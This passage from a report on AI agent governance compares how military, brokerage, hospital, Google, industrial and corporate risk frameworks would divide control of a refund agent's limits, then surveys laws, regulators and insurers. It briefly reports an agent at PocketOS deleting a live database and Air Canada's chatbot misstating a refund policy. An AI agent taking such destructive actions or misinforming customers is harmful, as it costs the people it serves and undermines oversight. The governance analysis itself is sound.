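For serious and high risks, a "user representative" must also agree before an official accepts the risk. This is the command that speaks for the system's users or, during tests and similar events, the command responsible for the people and equipment at risk. Forbes (2015), in the US Air Force presentation *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems*, explains that users face the danger and acquisition officials don't. The representative must have equivalent rank to the official accepting the risk, so a general cannot get approval from a captain. This rule might have helped at Thiokol,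 whose managers were dealing with a customer they could not risk upsetting.

In the Air Force procedure that Forbes describes, the user representative can block acceptance of a high risk, but neither the representative, the program manager, nor the head of acquisition can ground the aircraft. If the three fail to agree, the commander of each unit that flies the aircraft decides whether to ground that unit's aircraft or accept the risk and keep flying.

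Under the original rule, if engineers found a new high risk in an aircraft already in service, the Air Force had to get senior approval instantly or stop flying. This caused serious delays, so in 2015 it introduced a temporary exception. The program manager notifies both sides within 24 hours, and the risk counts as accepted for a short period, typically several days, unless either side objects. The manager must then ask for a longer period and explain what could reduce the risk.

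This keeps aircraft flying while people study the problem, but it also in effect treats a commander's silence as consent, even if the commander never read the notice. The short expiry date limits the damage, as long as nobody gets used to renewing it.

The standard's rules for software are particularly relevant to AI agents. Engineers usually cannot estimate from past data how likely software is to fail, so the standard considers how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. The highest of its five control categories is "autonomous", for software that can act without anyone being able to detect a problem and intervene safely. If a project skips the analysis and testing required for the most critical software, the standard treats the risk as high. The project's manager must then either pay for the tests or ask senior officials and the users to accept a high risk. A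 sponsor who had not tested an agent would have the same choice, so not knowing what the agent can do would count against giving it a generous limit.

Experience with the Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, shows how far practice can fall short. Four accidents have killed 20 service members since 2022, according to *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Of the 79 risk assessments the program office had made since 2010, 34 were still unresolved in June 2025. The 28 that were specific to the Osprey had a median age of about nine years.

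Crews and their units also lacked information. An Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing all eight people aboard. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), the same auditors' testimony to Congress, cites the accident investigation's finding that the program office had not passed on earlier risk assessments of the gearbox. Units that flew the Osprey had also raised maintenance and crew experience as top safety issues, but the program office considered these outside its risk process because each military service manages its own staff and training.

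The testimony does not evaluate the consent rule, and the Osprey might have done worse without it. But a right to agree to a risk does little for people who don't hear about it, or whose main worry is on someone else's list. As of July 2026, all five of GAO's recommendations were still open.

These rules are changing. The U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is an amended version of MIL-STD-882E, and according to slides published by NDIA, a defense industry association, a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering a successor. In November 2025, defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would replace program executive officers, who accept serious risks under the 2020 instruction. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* quotes his aim as "to increase acquisition risk in order to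 decrease operational risk". Leaders who want faster delivery can change who accepts a risk, so it helps if the users' right to object does not depend on one job title.

### Brokers: control by the party that has to pay

Stock exchanges deal with brokers, who are responsible for the orders they pass on. Before 2010, some brokers let fast-trading clients send orders straight to an exchange in the broker's name, without the broker checking the orders first. A client could make a huge mistake in seconds, and the broker had to pay any losses the client could not.

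The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Rule 15c3-5*, adopted in 2010, ended this practice. It requires brokers to block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or looks like an error, using systems under their "direct and exclusive control". A client can ask for a higher limit, but only the broker can grant it, and a dissatisfied client can take its business elsewhere. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

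Brokers can use an outside company's software for the controls if they keep exclusive control of it and check how it works, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*. They can hand certain regulatory checks to a client only if that client is also a broker, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. A retailer could similarly run its refund limit on a vendor's platform without letting the vendor choose the limit.

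The rule by itself did not prevent a costly failure at Knight Capital, a large US broker. On August 1, 2012, Knight's order-routing software started sending large numbers of unintended orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the change reactivated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In about 45 minutes, the software made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

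Knight had a strong reason to be careful because it was trading with its own money. It had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had never connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The company paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

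Giving control to the party that bears the losses does not help much if the limit is written down but not enforced. In the AI agent incidents at Replit and PocketOS, the software did not enforce the limits either.

Brokers also have trouble keeping their limits meaningful. FINRA supervises US brokers, and its *Market Access Rule* lists failures its examiners have found. Some firms set limits too high for their business or could not explain how they had chosen them. Others raised a limit during the trading day without getting approval or recording a reason, and had no procedure for ensuring that temporary increases ended. FINRA had reported the same problem with temporary increases in 2022, and had also found firms letting a trading venue set their limits. These lists suggest that a broker's legal control over its limits can come to exist in name only when nobody checks each change, though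 they do not show how common the failures are.

### English hospitals: sign-off by a clinician

In England, a health organization that introduces software for patient care must follow DCB0160, a National Health Service safety standard. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers the manufacturer. Under the 2018 version of DCB0160, senior management must appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be an experienced clinician with a current professional registration and knowledge of risk management.

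The organization lists the ways the software could harm patients, such as by showing one patient's allergies in another's record. It rates each hazard, decides how to control it and sets out the evidence in a safety case, which the clinical safety officer reviews and approves. Senior management then authorizes the software, knowing what risk remains.

The officer does not bear risk in the way a patient does, but doctors and nurses have professional duties that do not come from their employer, and they can lose their registration for serious misconduct. Unlike most sponsors of an AI agent, the officer therefore has something to lose by signing carelessly. This could also make the officer too cautious, because keeping software out of use does not put their registration at risk.

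The officer depends on the hospital for pay, time and access to the manufacturer's evidence, and a hospital that has already bought the software will not welcome a refusal. Sign-off also takes hours that a clinician could spend with patients. No published study appears to compare patient harm in organizations with strong and weak clinical safety officers, so the argument for the role is based mainly on its design.

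The manufacturer and the hospital have separate safety cases because the same software can be safe on one ward and dangerous on another. The safety of a refund agent varies between retailers in the same way, so a vendor's test results cannot replace the retailer's own.

### Google: a budget for errors

Google gives power to its site reliability engineers, who keep services running and get woken up at night to fix whatever breaks. Developers want to release new features, which can put the two groups at odds. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes how they avoid arguing about each release. They agree on how reliable a service should be, and the shortfall they will tolerate becomes an error budget.

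For example, a company might promise that its service will be available 99.9% of the time. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, that allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. If a bad release takes the service down for half an hour, 13.2 minutes are left for the rest of the 30 days. A promise of 99.99% would have allowed only 4.32 minutes.

Under the example policy in Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), developers can release changes until a service has used up its error budget for the previous four weeks. After that, they can release only urgent fixes and security updates until the service is reliable enough again. Product managers, developers and reliability engineers must all agree to the policy beforehand, and the chief technology officer settles disputes about how to apply it.

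As a stronger measure, the engineers can hand a service back to its developers if it creates too much repair work and the developers don't improve it. The developers then have to answer the alarms themselves, including at night.

Unlike most safety rules, an error budget also discourages too much caution. A team that never uses any of its budget is probably releasing changes too slowly or spending too much on reliability. In the refund example, the budget would give the risk-bearers a reason to let the limit rise when the agent makes few mistakes.

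Most of the evidence comes from Google and other companies that like the method, and they have not published controlled comparisons. The method also requires errors that are easy to count. Monitoring software can detect when a website is down, but a wrongly refused refund looks like any other closed case.

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 10,000 claims a month and the company tolerates errors in 1% of them, or 100 claims. Staff audit 500 random claims and find eight mistakes, which suggests an error rate of 1.6%, or 160 claims a month. That is well over budget, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.8% to 3.1%. The sponsor could argue that the agent was within its budget, and the support team that it had used three times as much. They would need to agree on the sample size and the rule for borderline results before seeing any data.

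### Industrial sites: anyone can stop the work

Many industrial companies give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that looks dangerous. US rules for offshore oil and gas require it. Anyone on the site can stop work or refuse a task when there is imminent danger, without fear of punishment, and anyone told to stop must do so immediately. One designated person with "ultimate work authority" then decides when it is safe to restart and documents the decision.

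Restarting a job therefore takes more thought than stopping it. Unlike Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, the worker does not have to prove that the job is dangerous. The authority also covers only the job at hand, so the worker does not get to decide how the company should do it in future.

People often hesitate to stop work even when they have the authority to do so. The 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. Company policies had allowed everyone aboard to stop work, but the federal investigation concluded that failing to do so after several warnings had contributed to the blowout. Columbia's engineers also had the right to stop operations, but it did little to help them.

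The title of a 2018 study in *Safety Science* by Weber, MacGregor and colleagues begins "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done". A worker who stops a job visibly delays colleagues, but nobody sees the accident that didn't happen. Companies can make stopping easier by praising people who stop work for a good reason and turn out to be wrong. But if they measure safety by the number of stoppages, workers may start reporting trivial ones.

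This right also helps only if someone sees the danger in time. A support worker could suspend a refund agent after noticing three strange payments in an hour, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to stop it.

### The Three Lines Model: separate roles

The most widely used arrangement in large companies, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Three Lines Model* (2020), gives risk-bearers the least power. Operating managers deliver the company's products or services and manage the risks involved. Risk specialists advise them, monitor the risks and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, who are independent of management, check whether the whole system works and report to the board.

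Operating managers remain responsible for managing a risk. For the refund agent, the head of customer operations would choose the limit, the risk team could object, and the auditors would later examine how the decision was working. An objection can go up to senior management or the board, but the risk team has no veto under this model.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applies an earlier version of the model to AI companies. The teams that research and develop AI products manage the risks, specialists in areas such as risk and compliance support and challenge those teams, and internal audit gives the board an independent view. Schuett argues that this could reveal risks that nobody is covering and help boards oversee management, but acknowledges that there is little good evidence that the model works.

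The main criticism is that when several groups share responsibility, each can assume another has dealt with the problem. After the financial crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) found that the three lines had given banks a "wholly misplaced sense of security". In its view, the system had blurred responsibility, and risk and compliance staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. The manager who made a decision and the risk team that reviewed it can each tell the board that the other was responsible.

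The commission studied banks in trouble, so its evidence has the same bias as accident investigations. Studies of larger samples of banks are more favorable to independent risk staff. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it, and performed better. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive.

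These are some of the few statistical results on where risk staff should sit in a company. They do not prove causation, because a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and make safer loans. They also do not test the effect of a veto, since a chief risk officer can have influence without the final decision. But they include banks that came through the crisis well, whereas accident reports cover only failures, and they are consistent with Hopkins's argument that reporting lines matter.

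### The designs applied to the refund agent

Each arrangement divides control of the refund limit differently. The table shows one way the retailer could copy them.

| Design | Who sets the limit | Who can raise it | Who can lower it | Who can suspend the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's consent | The head of customer operations, if an independent specialist and representatives of finance, support and customers agree | The same people, in the same way | The head of customer operations | The head of customer operations, or a senior executive after a dispute |
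| Military risk levels | The head of customer operations for small risks; a senior executive for large ones, if finance and support agree | Whoever could accept the new level of risk | The head of customer operations | Each support center, for its own claims |
| Broker's control | Finance | Finance | Finance | Finance, with software that blocks payments above the limit |
| Clinician's sign-off | Senior management, once a qualified reviewer has approved the safety case | Senior management, after a new review | Senior management | Senior management, on the reviewer's advice |
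| Error budget | Customer operations, engineers and support, who also agree on an error rate | Customer operations, while errors stay within the budget | The agreed policy, once errors exceed it | Support, by handing the claims back to customer operations |
| Stop-work authority | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Any employee, with one named manager deciding when to restart |
| Three Lines Model | The head of customer operations | The head of customer operations, after hearing the risk team | The head of customer operations | The head of customer operations, or a senior executive if the risk team objects |

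Suppose the head of customer operations wants to raise the limit from $500 to $800 for the holiday season. Under the Three Lines Model, the risk team can object, but the increase goes ahead unless someone senior intervenes. Under NASA's approach, finance and support must agree, and the approval must include recorded assumptions and a review date. With an error budget, the answer depends on how many mistakes the agent made in the autumn. Under the military approach, the approver depends on the size of the possible loss. An $800 limit with a low daily total might need only the sponsor's approval, while permission to close customer accounts would require approval from an executive and consent from the affected departments.

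Brokers earn money when their clients trade, so they have a reason to set limits high enough to be useful. The retailer's finance department gets no commission on fast refunds. Under the broker's rule, which looks simplest because finance could just refuse, it would probably set the limit too low unless it got some credit for the agent's savings.

Stop-work authority avoids this problem because it does not let anyone choose a new limit. But as in the economic example, it works only if the sponsor must then propose one. If the old limit returned automatically when the agent restarted, the sponsor would have no reason to propose a lower one, so someone other than the sponsor should decide whether to restart the agent.

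Customers are the hardest group to include. NASA's Administrator consents to risk on the public's behalf, and a retailer could give a similar role to someone outside customer operations who handles complaints. Customers would not have chosen this person, so their consent would be nominal. But the person would be responsible for asking how many valid claims the agent refused, which finance has little reason to ask.

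Some of these designs can be combined. Finance could control a ceiling on daily refunds, the sponsor could adjust the everyday limit below it as long as errors stayed within budget, and any support worker could suspend the agent. Temporary increases would end automatically, which would avoid the problem FINRA keeps finding at brokers. But each addition takes staff time, and a small retailer might not have enough people to separate the roles.

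In the economic example, a limit set $200 above or below the best level costs the firm $40,000 a year, or about $770 a week, so waiting two weeks for consent to fix it costs about $1,500. Because the cost is the same in either direction, there is no strong reason to make lowering the limit for ordinary refunds much easier than raising it. The reason to let anyone suspend the agent is the risk of a sudden failure, such as a software update that makes it approve every claim. In that case, waiting even a day for a meeting could cost more than a year of slightly wrong limits.

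## Laws, official guidance and insurance terms for AI agents

Most laws and official guidance hold a company responsible for what its agent does and let it decide who sets the agent's limits, so a company can usually choose among these designs. The table shows the situation as of December 2026.

| Text | Status | Who has to set or approve an agent's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Suggests tasks for leaders, product teams, security teams and users |
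| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Binding, but postponed to December 2027 or later | Nobody in particular, though overseers must have authority |
| US guidance on banks' models | In effect, but excludes agents | Nobody |
| Singapore's AI guidelines for financial firms | Issued, with the first parts taking effect in October 2027 | The draft made the board and senior management responsible for oversight |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | In force | A named executive answers for the area but need not set the limit |
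| German Works Constitution Act | In force | The works council must agree to systems that can monitor staff |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Small-claims ruling that does not bind other courts | Nobody, but the company is liable |

### Rules written for AI

Singapore's framework, which the government launched in January 2026, comes closest to dividing the work among people inside a company. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The framework suggests that senior leaders decide where the company may use agents, while product and security teams build the controls. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds that each agent should have its own identity, tied to a user or a supervising agent, so that someone is accountable. If the supervisor is another agent, the company has to trace the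 chain of supervision back to a person.

CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* notes that the framework is a best-practice guide, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. A retailer could also follow the framework closely and still let the sponsor set the refund limit, because it does not require agreement from the people who would bear the losses.

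Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires organizations that use "high-risk" AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employee who can watch an agent but not stop it would lack that authority. Organizations must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

But Article 26 leaves the company free to organize its own staff. The company could appoint the sponsor, someone who works for the sponsor, or an independent risk team to oversee the system. Article 26 also doesn't assign anyone to choose the system's limits, which is a separate task from overseeing the system within them.

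These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force and postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems is December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in 2028. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. A refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, but one that decided who could have store credit, or rated the support workers, could be.

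### Bank supervisors

In 2011, long before AI agents existed, US bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money because a mathematical model is wrong or misused. Business units were responsible for the model risk in their own strategies. People who neither built nor used a model had to check it. Control staff were supposed to have the authority to restrict its use, so a bank that followed the guidance had something close to an independent risk function with a veto.

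The supervisors withdrew that guidance on April 17, 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The replacement does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the OCC, one of the three agencies involved, calls "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should rely on their own risk management and governance for tools the guidance leaves out, according to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies planned to ask for information about generative and agentic AI later, and that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

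A bank can still apply the 2011 division of roles to its agents as a reasonable starting point, but it would not be enough. Checking a model mainly means testing whether its answers are accurate, while the damage an agent can do also depends on what it can access. An accuracy test would not have found the token that let PocketOS's agent delete a live database.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, took the opposite approach and included agents. Its guidelines, issued on October 7, 2026, apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect a year later. In the November 2025 draft, MAS set expectations for the board and senior management, Fintech News Singapore reports. It also asked firms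 to consider how much they rely on each AI system, including how much freedom the system has. Such expectations make senior people responsible for having a process, but a board could meet them without discussing a particular agent's limit.

MAS has also worked with banks and technology firms on a more detailed proposal. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes this July 2026 framework for governing agents while they run. It is an industry proposal, so firms do not have to follow it.

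### The UK's named executives

The UK goes further than most countries in holding individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can fine the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, and the firm is not allowed to pay the fine.

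The regime has no separate role for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, said in 2024 that a firm's chief operations executive is usually responsible for technology and its chief risk officer for risk controls. The head of a business unit may also be a senior manager. Several executives could therefore share responsibility for a bank's lending agent, even though only one of them sponsored it.

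In November 2026, the FCA set out its expectations for agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the firm and its senior managers stay responsible even when a supplier built the system. Firms must also show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have. An executive who did not know about a vendor's default threshold would struggle to show this. The expectations do not require any particular person to choose the threshold.

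The main uncertainty is what counts as a reasonable step. The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned and published in July 2026, found the regime robust where AI helps people make decisions. It predicted that more autonomous systems would make it harder to identify who is responsible and to keep people meaningfully in control, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026). TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains that the review describes autonomy as a spectrum of five human roles. These roles match those in Feng and colleagues' levels. Aveni, which sells AI to financial firms, reports that the pressure on the regime starts at the approver and observer stages. The refund agent is at the approver stage.

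Parliament's Treasury Committee had already called in January 2026 for guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need about AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. HCR Law raised the practical question of whether a manager can decide about a tool after learning only its general features.

The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on October 19. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists governance and accountability among the three main subjects. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

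### Whether personal liability makes executives careful

The economic argument for a regime like this is that a personal fine makes executives bear some of the losses they would otherwise leave to others.

Some historical evidence supports this. In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when bank managers could lose their own property if the bank failed. New laws protected the wife's property in marriages after a certain date, so some bankers had less to lose than others. Banks run by the better-protected bankers borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression that followed. A banker's wedding date has little to do with his character, so this evidence is more convincing than a simple comparison of cautious and reckless banks. But those bankers could lose much of their household's property,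 while a modern executive usually risks a fine, a ban or a damaged career.

The evidence on the UK regime itself is weaker. When the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behavior. The firms were answering their own supervisor, and the survey did not measure losses or compare the firms with similar ones outside the regime.

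The best-known technology case began in 2018, when the bank TSB moved its customer records to a new system and many customers lost access to their accounts, some for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier running the new system. He had relied too heavily on the supplier's assurances that it was ready.

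Supporters can say that Abarca was responsible for checking the supplier and did not do it well enough. Executives who accept a vendor's claims about an AI agent should probably take note. Critics can reply that the whole board had approved the move, and a review by the law firm Slaughter and May criticized the board for not challenging the plan enough. Regulators are not known to have fined any other TSB executive, which could mean that Abarca was a scapegoat or that only he had failed in a specific duty.

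The paperwork objection is stronger, because the regime punishes a manager for failing to take reasonable steps, as a negligence rule does. In the refund example, a careful sponsor who had to pay only if careless chose a limit of $1,200, at which the company gained nothing. Similarly, a bank executive with a file of test results and meeting notes could expect no fine and still benefit from an agent with generous limits. A regulator could reduce this problem by counting the choice of limit among the steps that must be reasonable, and asking why the limit was not lower.

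Parliament originally chose a harsher rule in a 2013 law, which would have required senior managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this requirement before the regime began, so regulators now have to prove that a manager did not take such steps. The harsher version would have given executives even more reason to document everything, and perhaps to refuse useful projects. An executive who could be fined for an agent's failure but gets nothing for its success has much the same incentive as the compliance officer who prefers a limit of zero.

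Firms have complained about the cost of the regime, and the UK government has said it wants to halve the burden. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* sets out the government's final changes, and the two regulators published theirs in April 2026. According to Aveni, the firms that responded to the Mills Review wanted clearer guidance on how the accountability model applies to AI, and none wanted to change the model itself.

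However, clearer guidance could lead executives to think less carefully. In the experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, people thought more carefully when they did not know what their audience wanted to hear. With a detailed checklist, executives would know exactly what the FCA wants to hear, and they might complete it without thinking about their own agent. Applying laboratory results to this situation is a large extrapolation, and executives also need to know what the law requires. As a compromise, the FCA could specify the questions executives must be able to answer, such as what the agent could do at worst, without prescribing the answers.

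FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* reported in mid-2026 that no enforcement case had yet tested how a senior manager should oversee AI. Until one does, personal liability probably gives executives good reason to ask for tests and record who chose the limit, but there is less reason to expect it to lead them to the right limit.

### Employees' rights

The people who repair an agent's mistakes are often employees who take no part in executive meetings. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, but it does not require their consent. This duty has the same postponed start date as the rest of the article, and it would not cover most refund agents.

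German law gives employees more power. In workplaces with a works council, a body elected by the staff, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The courts apply this rule to technology that could be used for monitoring, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way. If the two sides cannot agree, the decision goes to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. Since 2021, employers have also had to inform the council about planned uses of AI in working procedures, and the council can bring in an expert to assess them.

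A German works council would normally have to agree to the retailer's agent, because the system would record which support worker approved each refund and how long it took. This right of consent covers monitoring rather than the agent's limits, so the council probably could not insist on a limit of $300 instead of $500. But it can bargain, and an employer that wants the agent running soon may accept other conditions. The council must also agree to overtime, which the support team would need after a bad batch of refunds.

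The right to object to monitoring can also make an agent harder to control. An organization might test whether approvers are still reading requests, for example by planting faulty ones. Such tests monitor employees, so a works council could refuse them or demand that managers never see individual results. A sensible agreement would probably allow the tests but report only team-wide results.

This protection also has gaps. In January 2024, a labor court in Hamburg ruled that a works council could not stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did with it. An employee who connects a personal agent to company data could therefore create risks for colleagues that the council has no right to discuss under this rule. Many German workplaces have no works council.

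### Customers and the courts

Customers can sometimes sue over what an agent did, even though they cannot agree to its limits in advance. The best-known early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

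Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The chatbot only gave information and could not pay refunds, but the reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an agent that can. The tribunal did not consider who at Air Canada had set up the chatbot or approved its answers.

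Lawmakers have since barred similar defenses. A 2024 Utah law prevents a company accused of breaking consumer protection law from arguing in its defense that generative AI made the statement. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants there can still argue that they were not at fault for other reasons.

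Vendors can also be held liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US judge ruled in 2024 that job applicants could pursue a discrimination claim against a hiring software company, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. At that early stage, the judge did not decide whether the software discriminated. In the EU, new product liability rules that cover software apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help a customer whose refund an AI agent wrongly refused. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

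Lawsuits make the company bear some of its customers' losses. In the refund example, counting harm to customers lowers the best limit from $600 to $400. But if customers recovered only a tenth of their losses from the company, its preferred limit would fall to about $571. Few people will go to a tribunal over a $60 refund, so liability does little to prevent small losses spread over many customers unless a regulator or a group lawsuit combines them.

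EU data protection law instead restricts decisions made entirely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and generally gives the people affected a right to human review. For a refused loan, this is close to a legally required approval gate, although the review may happen only after the customer objects. A refused refund would rarely be serious enough to qualify.

### What insurers can require

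Before agreeing to bear a company's risk, an insurer can exclude losses caused by AI, charge more to cover them, or cover them only if the company keeps its agents within agreed limits.

Some insurers have chosen to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, covering almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

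US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT cited in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The growth must have started from a very small number, since few people used such systems in 2021. The report also found significant gaps in standard insurance policies. A company may therefore believe it has cover for an agent's mistakes when it does not, and the person who set the threshold may never have read the policy.

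Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering policies for losses from underperforming AI systems. They assess the system first and pay if its performance later falls well below its initial level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US startup, developed a standard for AI agents and combines insurance with audits against that standard. Both approaches require someone outside the sponsor's department to test the agent, and they give the tester a financial reason to be accurate.

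Insurance without conditions would make the retailer's problem worse. If an insurer covered 80% of the refund agent's losses for a fixed premium, the retailer would weigh all the savings against only a fifth of the losses. Its preferred limit would rise from $600 to $1,000, the limit the sponsor would have chosen alone. The insurer's yearly payments would rise from $144,000 to $400,000. The insurer would therefore have good reason to write a maximum refund into the policy, which would set the agent's outer limit.

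Insurers may be less effective in this role than they seem. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, the legal scholars Abraham and Schwarcz argue that insurers often lack the data or the incentive to make their customers safer. If an insurer pays to learn which limits work best, competitors may copy them, and if it imposes strict conditions, it may lose customers to a less demanding rival. Insurers also have only a few years of claims involving AI agents to learn from, and each new model may behave differently.

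The people who configure the agent also need to know the insurance conditions. Finance or legal staff usually negotiate the policy, while a platform engineer or the sponsor's team changes the settings. If the policy requires a person to approve every refund over $600 and someone raises that threshold to $800 for the holidays, the insurer could refuse to pay for resulting losses. The simplest protection is to have the software block any increase above the policy's threshold until whoever manages the policy agrees.
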